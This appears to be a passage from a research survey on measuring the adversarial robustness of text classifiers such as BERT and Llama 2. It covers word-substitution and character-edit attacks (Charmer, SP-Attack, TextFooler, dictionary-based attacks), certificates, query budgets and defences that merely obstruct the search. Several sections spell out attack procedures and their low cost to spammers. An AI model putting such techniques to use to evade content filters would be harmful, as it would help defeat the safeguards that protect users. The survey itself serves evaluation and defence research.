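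Yang and colleagues also estimate R from above and below. An attack that succeeds with five changes shows that R is at most four, so they designed an attack that uses as few changes as possible. At each step, the attack keeps the most promising altered texts and tests which position to change next. With up to five substitutes per word and at most 25% of the words changed, it fooled BERT on 89.9% of 1,000 correctly classified IMDB reviews, changing 4.5 words on average. TextFooler, with the same substitutes and constraints, succeeded on 71.4%.

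For the lower bound, they tested every version with up to r changes for each of 200 texts per dataset. The table gives the share of texts for which none of these versions made BERT fail.

| Dataset | Up to 1 word | Up to 2 words | Up to 3 words | Up to 4 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 80.0% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 32.5% |
| IMDB reviews | 87.3% | 74.1% | 61.5% | too slow |
| Natural language inference | 28.6% | 12.0% | 7.6% | 6.4% |

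On IMDB, confirming that a review withstood every change of up to three words took an average of nearly 1.8 hours.

For larger radii, Yang and colleagues estimated the share of versions that the classifier still labels correctly, which they call PR and which equals 1 − p under uniform sampling. They set r to 25% of the words and drew 5,000 versions for each of 1,000 test texts. The sample size comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For an estimate to lie within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough that

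N > ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.025 and δ = 0.005, this requires 4,794 samples.

BERT had a PR above 0.9 on 90.66% of the IMDB reviews. If the two samples of reviews were alike, at least 80% of reviews had both a PR above 0.9 and a failing version that the attack could find. On short film reviews, BERT had a PR above 0.9 for 90.97% of them and an LSTM for 79.22%.

Yang and colleagues use this to explain why BERT copes with natural noise but not with attacks. If a writer chooses among synonyms at random, every text in the perturbation set is one that somebody might have written, and those the classifier gets wrong are ordinary errors, like those on any test set. Almost every text has misclassified versions close to it, but they are a small proportion of all its versions, so random variation seldom produces one, whereas a search finds them.

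The explanation is plausible, but the experiment supports it less well than the headline figure suggests. A PR of 0.9 is a low threshold. A review with exactly that PR would be classified correctly on all of ten random queries 35% of the time, and on all of fifty 0.5% of the time, so a spammer who swapped synonyms at random would soon get past the classifier. Most of the estimates were closer to 1, but a margin of 2.5 points is too wide to distinguish a p of 2% from a p of one in a billion.

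Uniform sampling is also a poor model of natural noise. If each word in a 215-word review has five substitutes, about 94% of the versions with at most 53 changed words have exactly 53, because there are far more ways to change 53 words than 52. A typical sample therefore replaces about a quarter of the review, whereas a careless writer might alter two or three words.

### Robustness to a single changed word

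Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, considered only single-word substitutions, so the failing ones can be counted exactly. They had noticed that many successful attacks changed only one word, and often the same word. For example, inserting "online" repeatedly made the classifier label business news as technology news.

Their measure, ρ, considers every pair of a correctly classified text and a word from the classifier's vocabulary of about 30,000. A pair counts as robust if the word does not change the prediction at any position in the text. ρ is the share of robust pairs, so

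ρ = 1 − the average, over all words, of the share of texts that the word can flip.

This measure combines the two approaches by taking the worst position for each word and then averaging over words. The 9.1% of pairs that failed on AG News, where texts average 43 words, therefore correspond to between about 0.2% and 9.1% of all single-word changes. The measure also has no similarity filter, so replacing "great" with "terrible" counts as a failure if the prediction changes, even though the new prediction may be right.

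Xu and colleagues computed ρ exactly for BERT and found 90.9% on AG News and 83.8% on short film reviews. The computations took 197 and 115 hours, respectively, on one graphics processor. For large-scale use, they rank the substitutions with a gradient estimate and stop checking after a long run without a flip. This can miss flips, so it gives an upper bound on ρ, which was 91.5% for AG News and 86.4% for the film reviews.

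An attacker who knows which words most often flip the classifier's prediction is far more successful than one who uses an average word. SP-Attack, which Xu and colleagues built from the 50 words with the highest flip rates, succeeded on 82.7% of AG News items and 93.5% of film reviews by replacing a single word, counting only altered texts that stayed similar to the original. The same news classifier therefore scores 90.9% when averaged over words and 17.3% against SP-Attack. Finding the 50 words requires the model's gradients, but Xu and colleagues point out that an insider could leak the list to people who have no access to the model.

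The choice of measure also affects which defence looks better. The table shows BERT's results on the film reviews after different kinds of training. A2T, an earlier method, trains on gradient-based attacks, and SP-Defense trains on single-word changes, half of them chosen by gradient.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ρ on test texts | SP-Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.7% | 77.2% | 93.5% |
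| Random word changes | 87.5% | 80.7% | 84.2% |
| A2T | 88.3% | 76.2% | 69.3% |
| SP-Defense | 87.5% | 83.1% | 61.8% |

SP-Defense is best on both ρ and attack success rate. A2T has a lower ρ than standard training but also a much lower attack success rate. Training on random changes raises ρ but helps less against the attack, so an evaluator using only ρ would have chosen it over A2T. ρ also depends on the texts used to measure it. SP-Defense raised it to 99.8% on training reviews but only to 83.1% on test reviews.

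Chandler (2025), in the MIT news article *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, reports that a tenth of 1% of the vocabulary could account for almost half of all reversals in some applications. This cannot be right for the two datasets with exact counts, because those 30 words would account for at most about 1% of reversals even if they flipped every text. The paper itself reports the share of texts that such words can flip, which is as much as 38.7% for news and 49.4% for film reviews.

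### Who chooses the distribution

Defenders of the worst case reply that an adversary does not draw from D, but submits a failing version if they know one. This is equivalent to a distribution with all its probability on one text, so p is 1. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, formalize this argument by scoring a classifier under the most damaging distribution in a permitted family. They prove that this score is at least the robust accuracy and at most the score under any distribution in the family. If the family includes every distribution, the score equals robust accuracy.

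If one of a text's million versions fails, the probability p of sampling a failing version is one in a million under uniform sampling. If the adversary may make any version up to 1,000 times as likely, p can reach 0.001, and without a limit it can reach 1. Letting the adversary pick the distribution still leaves the evaluator to choose the family of allowed distributions, and that choice can change p by a factor of a million.

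For images, researchers usually assume uniform or Gaussian noise, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues consider merely illustrative. Researchers have much less experience with text. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists 15 studies that estimate such probabilities, and only one perturbs text, by altering characters in an image generator's prompts. A distribution based on typing errors would probably give a quite different p from one based on synonyms, and neither is standard.

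Zhao accepts much of the reply, linking the worst case to security and the failure share to reliability, which only requires keeping the risk below an acceptable threshold. That threshold depends on volume, since a filter with p at one in a million makes about 1,000 errors from chance variation when it processes a billion ordinary messages. Wu and Hilton warn that rare inputs can become common when an adversary shifts the distribution. A spammer who finds one failing version can send it a million times, and the filter's error rate then depends on how many copies arrive, however small the measured p was.

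## How far measured accuracy lies above the true worst case

Accuracy under attack overstates robust accuracy when attacks miss texts that the model can be made to misclassify. The smaller this gap is, the less a proof of robustness adds to the result of a good attack. Researchers need robust accuracy itself to measure the gap, and they can compute it only when the perturbation set is small enough to check in full.

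### Counting the texts within one or two edits

Sets defined by edit distance are easy to count. Take the word "good" and put an empty slot before, between and after its letters. This gives nine positions, four with letters and five empty. Filling an empty slot is an insertion, emptying a letter's position is a deletion, and changing one letter to another is a replacement. A text of L characters has 2L + 1 positions, and each can hold any of the |V| characters in the alphabet or nothing. The number of texts within one edit is therefore at most

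(|V| + 1) × (2L + 1).

For "good" and 26 letters, the formula gives 243. The true number is 230, because some edits have the same result. For example, inserting an "o" in any of three places produces "goood".

Abad Rocamora and colleagues' 2025 paper on certificates counted up to 33,742 texts within one edit of a film-review sentence from SST-2 and up to 85,686 for an AG News item. A program can run a small classifier on all of them and compute its exact robust accuracy. Earlier work on certificates allowed only replacements by neighbouring keys, which left at most 722 texts per news item.

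Checking every text within two edits of this news item is impractical. Each of the 85,686 texts one edit away has about as many neighbours of its own, and the order of the two edits rarely matters, so there are roughly 85,686² / 2, or 3.7 billion, texts to check. At a thousand texts per second, this would take about six weeks, compared with 86 seconds for one edit.

### Charmer's search

Charmer, the gradient-free attack that Abad Rocamora and colleagues published in 2024, tries only a small part of this set. Its loss is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct label, so the classifier makes an error when the loss reaches zero. The attack works as follows:

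1. Put a test character, in practice a space, into each of the 2L + 1 positions in turn, and record the loss. If a position already holds a space, delete it instead.
2. Keep the n positions with the highest losses.
3. Try every character in the alphabet, and a deletion, at each of these positions.
4. Keep the altered text with the highest loss. Stop if the classifier mislabels it, and otherwise return to step 1 with this text until the edit budget runs out.

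For a 200-character text and a 70-character alphabet, checking every text within one edit takes about 28,000 queries, while Charmer takes 1,800 at n = 20.

Charmer can miss an error for two reasons. First, step 2 may discard a position where a space barely raises the loss but another character would raise it a lot. Second, the search keeps only one text after each edit, so it can miss two edits that together cause an error if neither raises the loss much alone. With a budget of one edit, only the first reason applies.

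Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested that choice of positions on BERT with SST-2 sentences, which have 214 positions on average. They allowed one edit and compared searching only n positions, for different values of n, with searching every position. The success rate rose with n, but only slowly beyond 20, and it was much lower at every n when the positions were chosen at random.

### A certificate from the slope of the margin

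LipsLev, the certification method in the 2025 paper, starts from the margin between the correct label and a rival label. Suppose that one edit can never change the margin by more than G. For any two texts S and S′,

|margin(S) − margin(S′)| ≤ G × edit distance(S, S′).

If one edit can change the margin by at most G, then G is a Lipschitz constant. With a margin of 7 and G = 3, the margin cannot reach zero in fewer than three edits, so two edits cannot change the prediction. The certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down. When there are several rival labels, it is the smallest of their radii.

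Abad Rocamora and colleagues calculate G layer by layer for a convolutional classifier. Edit distance applies only to texts, and the layers inside the network hold sequences of vectors, possibly of different lengths. They therefore use a related distance that adds up the lengths of inserted and deleted vectors and the distances between replaced ones. Three numbers then determine G for a network with one convolutional layer:

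- the most that one edit can change the character vectors, which is either the length of the longest vector or the greatest distance between any two
- the most that the convolution can enlarge this change, found by adding up how far the weight matrix for each place in its window can stretch a vector
- the distance between the final layer's weights for the two labels.

G is the product of the three factors, so factors of 1.5, 4 and 0.5 give G = 3, as in the example. ReLU cannot enlarge a change, so it adds no factor. The bound covers insertions and deletions as well as replacements, and it needs only one pass through the network. It can be loose because it multiplies the worst case of each layer, even when no single edit produces all of those worst cases at once.

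Ordinary training makes G far too large. On SST-2, a classifier with 87.2% clean accuracy had a G of 129 and no certified texts. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by the layer's own constant during training, which keeps G at or below 1. In the same test, a classifier trained this way had 7.2% certified accuracy, but its clean accuracy fell to 66.6%, not far above the 55.7% it would get by always giving the same label.

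### Attack, proof and exact answer side by side

The same paper compares Charmer, two certificates and full enumeration on the same classifiers. The table gives averages over three training runs, each tested on up to 1,000 texts, or 50 for the fake-news articles. The adversary may make one edit. All four rows use Euclidean length (p = 2) as the size of a vector.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Under Charmer | Exact robust accuracy | Lipschitz certificate | Interval certificate |
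|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80% | 62.20% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 29.10% |
| SST-2 | 69.95% | 48.81% | 48.78% | 14.57% | 16.06% |
| IMDB | 60.60% | 46.87% | 46.73% | 8.67% | 37.57% |
| Fake news | 98.00% | 88.67% | 88.67% | 87.33% | 87.33% |

On AG News, the accuracy measured with Charmer is 0.13 percentage points too high, which is about four texts over three runs of 1,000. Enumeration found roughly 382 texts that the classifier labelled correctly but could be made to mislabel with a single edit, and Charmer found an error for all but about four of them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other ways of measuring vectors. Across all twelve combinations, the largest difference was 0.17 points.

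The certificates are much further from the true robust accuracy than the attack result is. For AG News, the Lipschitz certificate is 23 points too low and the interval certificate is 33 points too low. Together, the attack result and the Lipschitz certificate only limit robust accuracy to between 38.80% and 62.20%, and the true value is almost exactly at the top of that range.

The interval certificate also has no practical use here. To cover insertions and deletions, it has to run every text in the set through the convolution before computing interval bounds on the results. That took 32 seconds per news item, slightly longer than the 29 seconds for enumeration, which gives the exact answer. Charmer took 7 seconds and the Lipschitz certificate about 0.01 seconds.

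With two edits, the true worst-case accuracy is known only within bounds. On AG News, it lies between the Lipschitz certificate of 13.93% and the 46.47% measured under Charmer, a range of 32.5 points. The range is 30 points for SST-2 and 34 for IMDB. It is only 7 points for the fake-news articles, but with 50 texts the sampling error is larger than that.

The one-edit results only partly support the assumption that the true worst-case accuracy is again near the top of the range. They test how Charmer chooses positions, but not the effect of keeping a single text after each edit, which begins to matter at two edits, where enumeration stops.

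Randomized smoothing does not narrow the range either. Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied RS-Del, an earlier smoothing method based on random deletion, to the same classifiers. On SST-2, it certified 22.40% of texts against one edit, compared with 14.57% for LipsLev, but this certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, whose clean accuracy was 59.17%. On AG News, RS-Del certified 4.60% of texts.

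These classifiers are also very simple, with a single convolutional layer each. The AG News one misclassifies a quarter of ordinary news items, compared with about one in twenty for BERT. Training also forced their scores to change slowly with each edit, which may make them easier to search than an ordinary network. Adding layers lowered both clean and certified accuracy.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues name several obstacles to extending their certificate to transformers. One edit can change several tokens, so researchers would also need a bound on the tokenizer. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Transformers that read single characters avoid the tokenizer but are known to perform poorly on such tasks.

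### Different searches on the same set

For transformers, exact worst-case accuracy is known only for very small sets of allowed changes. Yang and colleagues, for example, enumerated changes of up to four words for BERT. For larger sets, their comparison of attacks shows how much measured accuracy depends on the search, because all the attacks had the same substitutes and the same limit on changed words. Yang and colleagues designed one of the attacks, PDP, to use few changes. Another, SemPSO, improves a population of texts together. The table shows what share of the texts classified correctly before each attack were still classified correctly after it.

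| Dataset | TextFooler | SemPSO | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 66.2% | 39.3% | 35.0% |
| IMDB reviews | 28.6% | 12.9% | 10.1% |
| Natural language inference | 36.4% | 41.3% | 15.5% |

Robust accuracy cannot exceed the lowest figure in each row of the table, so the TextFooler result was at least 31 percentage points too high on the short film reviews and at least 21 too high on natural language inference. Both errors are far larger than Charmer's in the convolutional experiment, and TextFooler remains the standard attack in papers on defences.

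The enumeration gives a rough idea of how many vulnerable reviews PDP missed. A 20-word review allows five changed words under the 25% limit. In a separate sample of 200 reviews, 60.0% withstood every change of up to two words and 32.5% withstood every change of up to four. TextFooler, with five changes allowed, left a larger share of reviews correctly classified than an exhaustive search did with two. PDP's 35.0% is close to the exact figure for four words, so it probably missed far fewer vulnerable reviews than TextFooler, though allowing a fifth word would lower the exact figure further. The comparison is inexact because the samples differ and shorter reviews allow fewer changes.

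### Different attacks on BERT and Llama 2

Results vary even more between attacks with different perturbation sets. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tested attacks that replace or misspell words, using the same AG News BERT classifier on which Charmer beat three gradient-based attacks. The table includes the average edit distance between the original and altered texts. Charmer-Fast is Charmer with n = 1.

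| Attack | Year | Success rate | Average edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 2020 | 17.09% | 15.1 |
| BERT-Attack | 2020 | 29.90% | 20.7 |
| DeepWordBug | 2018 | 60.51% | 11.8 |
| TextFooler | 2020 | 78.98% | 53.2 |
| Pruthi and colleagues' attack | 2019 | 90.02% | 6.3 |
| Charmer-Fast | 2024 | 95.86% | 4.9 |
| Charmer | 2024 | 98.51% | 3.7 |

An evaluator who used only BAE would conclude that 83% of correctly classified news items were safe, but Charmer leaves only 1.5% correctly classified. Most of that difference cannot be attributed to search quality, because the attacks make different kinds of changes. BAE and TextFooler replace words, while Charmer changes up to 20 characters. TextFooler's average of 53 edits far exceeds that limit, and no synonym list contains Charmer's misspellings. BAE's altered texts also stayed closer to the originals than TextFooler's (average similarity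 0.97 versus 0.84), which suggests that BAE had fewer changes to choose from.

Attacks have not improved steadily over time. The 2019 attack by Pruthi and colleagues beats every attack in the comparison that came before Charmer. At each step it tries every character change its rules permit, which took 49 seconds per text, compared with 9 for Charmer. The rules forbid changing short words or the first or last letter of any word. On QNLI, a dataset of question and sentence pairs, it succeeded on only 17.70% of texts, while Charmer succeeded on 97.68%.

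The two versions of Charmer use the same kinds of edits and the same edit budget, so any difference in their results comes from the search. Raising n from 1 to 20 reduced the share of news items that survived the attack from 4.1% to 1.5%. On RTE, a small dataset for natural language inference, it reduced the share from 10.5% to 3.0%.

This matters for larger models, on which researchers often run only the narrower search. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used only Charmer-Fast on the seven-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, because each query took a lot of computation, and they narrowed the search further by first selecting the most important tokens. Charmer-Fast succeeded on 95.47% of SST-2 sentences, compared with 85.79% for TextFooler. On QNLI the rates were 93.51% and 64.04%. A wider search would probably have succeeded on some of the remaining texts.

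### Where the gap is still open

For undefended models and large edit budgets, the gap is now very small. With up to ten edits, Charmer fooled BERT on every SST-2 sentence that BERT had labelled correctly, so robust accuracy is exactly zero, with no proof needed. On AG News with up to 20 edits, robust accuracy is at most 1.5% of the correctly classified texts.

The gap between measured and worst-case accuracy matters for models that still look accurate after an attack, such as defended ones. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 sentences that Charmer had changed by one edit. Charmer's success rate with one edit fell from 64.02% to 20.34%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.43% to 87.20%. Accuracy under attack therefore rose from about 33% to 69%. Testing every one-edit variant of each sentence could confirm the 69% figure, but five edits allow too many variants to confirm a similar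 result this way.

Proofs can bring the lower bound on robust accuracy close to the accuracy measured under attack only for models trained for certification. Jia and colleagues' CNN with certified training, whose robust accuracy they bounded to within 0.8 points, remains a rare case. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, studied small classifiers of IMDB reviews, most of them state-space and recurrent models, which read a text in sequence and store what they have read in a fixed-size memory. When the models had standard training and each word had up to eight substitutes, accuracy under attack was about 50%, and interval bounds could not certify any accuracy. Their robust accuracy is therefore known only to lie between 0% and about 50%.

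Xie and Alanwar also measured how loose the interval bounds are, to explain why the proofs fail. For very small changes to the word vectors, they divided the largest loss of margin possible under the bounds by the largest loss predicted from the model's gradients. A perfect bound would give a ratio of 1. The ratio was between 508 and 178,000 for models with standard training, and between 1.65 and 2.01 after certified training.

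CROWN-IBP, a more elaborate proof method, did not help. It replaces some of the boxes with linear bounds that track how a network's outputs depend on its inputs. On three kinds of sequence model with certified training, it certified between 9% and 48% of reviews, while plain interval bounds certified between 38.5% and 59%. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to its boxes for the intermediate layers being looser than their own.

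For defended transformers, usually only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy is known. Verification would give a lower bound, but in 2026 Liu and colleagues still described it as being at a very early stage for transformers. The true robust accuracy of FreeLB++ on AG News could therefore be anywhere from zero to the 41.8% that Li and colleagues measured under greedy attacks. Yang and colleagues' experiment shows that accuracy measured under a greedy attack can be 30 points above the true worst case.

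## Whether the verdict on a model changes with the query limit

The greedy attacks in most tests of defences finish after a few hundred queries per text, so raising the query limit from 2,000 to 20,000 would hardly affect them. A higher limit lowers the measured accuracy only if the evaluator also runs a search that can use the extra queries. Yoo and colleagues measured how much such searches gain by giving every search the same perturbation set and letting each run to its end.

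The table shows their results for BERT on Yelp reviews with substitutes from HowNet. W is the number of words in the text, T the number of substitutes per word, b the beam width, p the number of texts in a population and g the number of generations.

| Search | Queries grow with | Attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ranking | W × T | 77.6% | 189 |
| Deletion ranking | W × T | 91.9% | 364 |
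| Full greedy search | W² × T | 93.2% | 3,668 |
| Genetic search | g × p × T | 89.3% | 11,015 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | b × W² × T | 95.6% | 19,810 |
| Particle swarm | g × p × W × T | 96.6% | 62,346 |

The two ranking searches rank the words once, whereas full greedy search compares every substitute for every word before each change. Particle swarm moves a population of texts towards the best versions found so far. The averages cover only successful attacks.

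Particle swarm used 171 times as many queries as deletion ranking, and its success rate was 4.7 percentage points higher. With WordNet substitutes, deletion ranking succeeded on 54.3% of reviews and particle swarm on 74.9%. A longer search can therefore make a small or large difference for the same model, and an evaluator cannot tell which without running one. The genetic search used 30 times as many queries as deletion ranking but succeeded less often, so more queries don't guarantee a harder test.

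### Why the curves cross

For a review of 150 words with eight substitutes each, deletion ranking uses 150 queries to rank the words and then eight to test each word's substitutes, so it gets through the whole review in 1,350 queries. Full greedy search needs 1,200 queries to choose its first change and almost as many to choose its second. It would need about 90,600 to change every word. Doubling the length of the review doubles the total for deletion ranking and roughly quadruples it for full greedy search.

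With a limit of 500 queries, deletion ranking tries substitutes for 43 words, while full greedy search is still evaluating candidates for its first change. With a limit of 20,000, deletion ranking stops long before the limit and cannot use the remaining queries, while full greedy search makes 17 changes, each the most damaging one available at that point.

Yoo and colleagues plotted success against the query limit, up to 20,000 queries on Yelp and 3,000 on the short film reviews (MR) and on SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference. On Yelp and MR, as in the example, the ranking searches led at low limits, and greedy and beam search later overtook them. At the lowest limits, gradient ranking and even a random order beat deletion ranking, because deletion ranking uses one query per word before its first replacement. Deletion ranking soon passed the random order.

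SNLI was an exception, because ranking the words used more queries than it saved. With word-vector substitutes, full greedy search had a success rate of 19.8% and averaged seven queries per successful attack, while deletion ranking had a success rate of 18.5% and averaged 22. The texts are short, and strict similarity rules probably left many words with no permitted substitute, in which case trying every substitute takes fewer queries than deleting each word in turn.

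### What one query limit hides

The amount of searching also affects comparisons between models. Yoo and colleagues attacked an LSTM as well as BERT, on two datasets with three sources of substitutes each. BERT was more robust in all six combinations, whichever search they used, but its lead was always smaller under beam search of width eight than under deletion ranking. The largest change was on MR with HowNet substitutes, where the gap in attack success rate fell from 27 points to eight. Deletion ranking succeeded on 53.6% of texts against BERT and 80.2% against the LSTM, while beam search succeeded on 81.2% and 88.8%.

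An evaluator limited to about 60 queries per text would therefore have reported that BERT was far more robust than the LSTM on those reviews. With about 600 queries, the evaluator would have reported that both models fail on most texts, BERT on slightly fewer. The results differ because many of BERT's errors took more queries to find.

A better report gives the whole curve of accuracy against Q. This needs no extra queries, because the evaluator can run each attack once at the highest limit and record the query at which each text first fails. The accuracy at any lower limit is the share of texts that have not failed by then, as in the ten-text table. This does not work for attacks whose steps depend on Q, such as PivotAttack. At each limit the evaluator should plot the lowest accuracy that any attack reached, since the best attack at 100 queries is often not the best at 10,000. If the curve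 is still falling at the highest limit, the last value is a loose upper bound on robust accuracy. The bound may be loose even if the curve is flat there, because the searches may have run out of steps.

### Defences that obstruct the search

A defence can raise accuracy under attack by making errors harder to find, without removing any. Li and colleagues observed this in SAFER and RanMASK. Their main comparison averaged the scores across altered copies of each text, but they also tested versions that count the copies' votes, again on AG News under the TextFooler attack.

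| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under attack, averaged scores | Under attack, votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words masked | 94.5% | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words masked | 91.7% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

With averaged scores, SAFER is 20 points behind FreeLB++, the best defence in the main comparison at 51.5%, but with votes it is 27 points ahead. Switching between the two versions requires no retraining, and their clean accuracy is the same.

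TextFooler relies on small changes in the score. Suppose that each of 100 copies gives the correct label a probability of 95%, and that a synonym lowers this to 80% in every copy. If the attack receives the average probability, it registers the drop, keeps the synonym and moves on to the next word. If it receives only the vote count, the result stays at 100 to 0 and the attack leaves the word unchanged, even if four such synonyms together would have flipped the label.

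Li and colleagues observed that the copies voted almost unanimously when they differed only slightly from the original, as in SAFER and the 5% version of RanMASK. Masking 90% of the words makes the copies very different from one another, so their votes are more likely to split and to shift gradually. This probably explains why voting improved the 90% version by only ten points.

Li and colleagues thought it might be unfair to compare voting defences with the others, because in 2021 researchers had no effective way to attack a vote. They recommend using averaged scores to prove that a defence works. Some of the 47-point gain for SAFER could still be real, since a vote and an average sometimes give different labels. One easy check would be to attack the averaging version and submit the resulting texts to the voting version. Another would be to run a label-only attack.

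A defender can reply that obstruction is useful against an attacker who really is limited. Li and colleagues themselves expect voting to help considerably in practice. If an attacker is limited to 300 queries and only knows how to run TextFooler, SAFER with votes protects about 79% of news items.

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) develop this idea for image classifiers in *Dashed Line Defense* and also show how fragile it can be. The defences they study change the scores a classifier returns but never the label, so robust accuracy is the same with or without them. Any gain in accuracy under attack comes only from obstructing the attack.

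Fu and colleagues first examined an earlier defence of this kind, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA). A score-based attack tries to reduce the margin. The first version of AAA reversed the order of margins within short intervals. With intervals of length 1, when an attack lowered the true margin from 0.8 to 0.6, the reported margin rose from 0.2 to 0.4. An attacker who knew this could look for higher reported margins instead. A later version mixed rising and falling stretches to prevent that, and its designers claimed that it withstood attackers who adapt. Fu and colleagues wrote an attack that lowers the reported margin until it gets stuck, then raises it until it gets stuck again, and keeps alternating. Accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

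Fu and colleagues' own defence splits the reported margin into two interleaved branches. In one of their settings, with intervals of length 1, true margins of 0.55, 0.45 and 0.35 are reported as about 0.69, 0.17 and 0.55. An attack that has reached 0.45 will reject the step to 0.35, because the reported margin rises from 0.17 to 0.55. Reversing direction does not help, since the attacker cannot tell which branch a score came from. In their tests on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, this defence kept a higher accuracy than AAA under adaptive attacks. However, they designed those attacks themselves, and AAA had also looked safe until other people attacked it. They say their defence neither helps nor harms against label-only attacks.

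Researchers working on images had learned the same lesson earlier from white-box attacks. Some defences masked the gradient, so that it no longer pointed towards the model's errors, although the errors remained. Fu and colleagues recount that Athalye and colleagues broke many of these defences in 2018 with adaptive attacks, which are designed with a particular defence in mind, and that Tramèr and colleagues set out general principles for designing such attacks in 2020. A vote that rarely changes similarly obstructs an attacker who sees only scores. A fixed attack such as TextFooler is then a poor test, since its failure could mean either that the model is robust or that the defence obstructs the attack.

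A comparison of defences should include at least one attack that does not depend on whatever the defence hides. If accuracy is 79% under a score-based attack and 35% under a label-only attack on the same perturbation set, the difference comes from obstructing the attacker's use of scores, which protects only against attackers who keep relying on them. Hiding the scores adds no protection where attackers see only labels.

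### When one attack helps the next

Real attackers can reuse what worked on earlier texts, which a limit of 100 queries per text doesn't account for. The attack in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (Li and Yang, 2022) keeps all its earlier queries, including the failures, and uses them in two ways. It fits a logistic regression that predicts from a query's words whether the query fooled the classifier, and attacks the words with the largest coefficients first, so it doesn't have to delete each word in turn. It also records the direction in word-vector space of the substitution that lowered the score most, and for the next word tries only synonyms in a similar direction.

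Li and Yang report that this reduces queries by a factor of 3 to 30. The upper end comes from a genetic attack on IMDB reviews, where the average number of queries fell from 6,493 to 212 and BERT's accuracy under attack fell from 45.7% to 13.6%. These results are hard to compare because Li and Yang took the original figures from another paper and changed how the genetic search scores words. The greedy attack is a fairer test. On IMDB, its average fell from 1,134 queries to 404, while accuracy under attack barely changed, at 13.6% and 13.4%. On Yelp and AG News, it needed a little over half as many queries as before.

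*BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) saves queries at the replacement stage. It keeps a table of how much each substitution lowered the score in earlier texts. When a word recurs, the attack tries only the substitutes that a statistical test identifies as more damaging than a benchmark candidate from the table. Across three models and three datasets, it used 32.6% fewer queries than TextFooler. Against BERT, accuracy under attack stayed within 1.3 points of TextFooler's.

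Lv and colleagues also varied the query limit, from 30 to 750 on MR and from 100 to 2,500 on IMDB and Yelp. At the lowest limits, their attack fooled BERT on several times as many texts as TextFooler did, but the two success rates converged as the limit rose. The success rate therefore depended mostly on the attack at low limits and mostly on the classifier and the perturbation set at high limits.

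An attacker can also learn in advance which substitutions work. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, built a dictionary of damaging substitutions for film reviews and applied the highest-scoring ones to each new text. After 2,000 practice attacks, the method succeeded on 99.70% of reviews with an average of 27.49 queries. In the same test, TextFooler succeeded on 99.01% and used an average of 106.73 queries.

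The average of 27.49 queries per text excludes the queries used to build the dictionary. Enhos and colleagues chose 200 frequent words and attacked 100 reviews containing each word. Attacking each of those 20,000 reviews just once would take about 2.1 million queries at TextFooler's average, and they attacked each one many times. The dictionary saves 79 queries per text, so it would have to be used on about 27,000 texts to save even 2.1 million queries.

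But the attacker can prepare without using the target. When Enhos and colleagues built the dictionary on a similar model, the attack still succeeded on 97.73% of reviews with an average of 31.22 queries, and on 99.29% with 30.01 after practice. The target's operator would see only about 30 queries per text, however many the attacker had made on a private model. Accuracy at Q is therefore hard to define unless the attacker's prior knowledge is specified. The results cover only the classification of reviews as positive or negative, and the most effective substitutions differed between types of model, so a dictionary may work less well on a target that is less similar to the attacker's model.

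*BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (Ghosh and Rusert, 2025) describes an attack that needs fewer queries to rank words and uses no memory of earlier texts. The attack removes each half of a text in turn, keeps the half whose removal lowers the score more, and repeats until one word is left. This takes about 2 × log₂(n) queries for n words. On IMDB, it took 17 queries to find the first word, compared with 231 for removing every word separately.

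However, the halving often misses the word that full deletion ranks first. In 583 of 1,000 IMDB reviews, that word was not among the first ten that BinarySelect found. In attacks on Yelp reviews, BinarySelect used 32% fewer queries but was five points less effective. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, avoid most of that loss by removing whole sentences first and then single words within the most influential sentence. Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, this cut the average on IMDB from 425 queries to 362, and the success rate fell only from 99% to 98%. Against Llama 3, it saved no queries. The usual ranking took 430 and the best sentence-based version took 436.

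Accuracy at a fixed low query limit goes out of date quickly because newer attacks find errors with fewer queries. A classifier that kept 60% of its accuracy at 100 queries under TextFooler might keep far less under an attack that has learned from a thousand earlier texts. Newer attacks have lowered accuracy much less when queries are unlimited, because most of them find roughly the same errors as TextFooler. An evaluator who wants a realistic limit should count queries over the whole campaign, including practice, and state how many texts the attacker meant to alter.

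### Money, computation and human time

A query count does not include the price of each query. Li and Yang estimated in 2022 that 1,000 queries of 500 characters to a commercial service would cost $0.50 to $1, so their improved greedy attack would fool a classifier on one IMDB review for roughly 20 to 40 cents. That price would do little to deter a spammer. Measuring cost in money also makes it possible to compare attacks that send short texts with those that send long ones.

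Howe and colleagues measured effort in computation, and their results depended on the unit they used. In the Qwen2.5 family, attacks needed a similar number of rounds to reach a given success rate whatever the size of the model, so by that measure larger models were no more robust. But attacks on larger models always took more arithmetic operations, because each round means running a larger network. An attacker who runs a private copy pays for those operations directly, whereas one who uses a commercial service pays the listed price, which may not closely track the number of operations.

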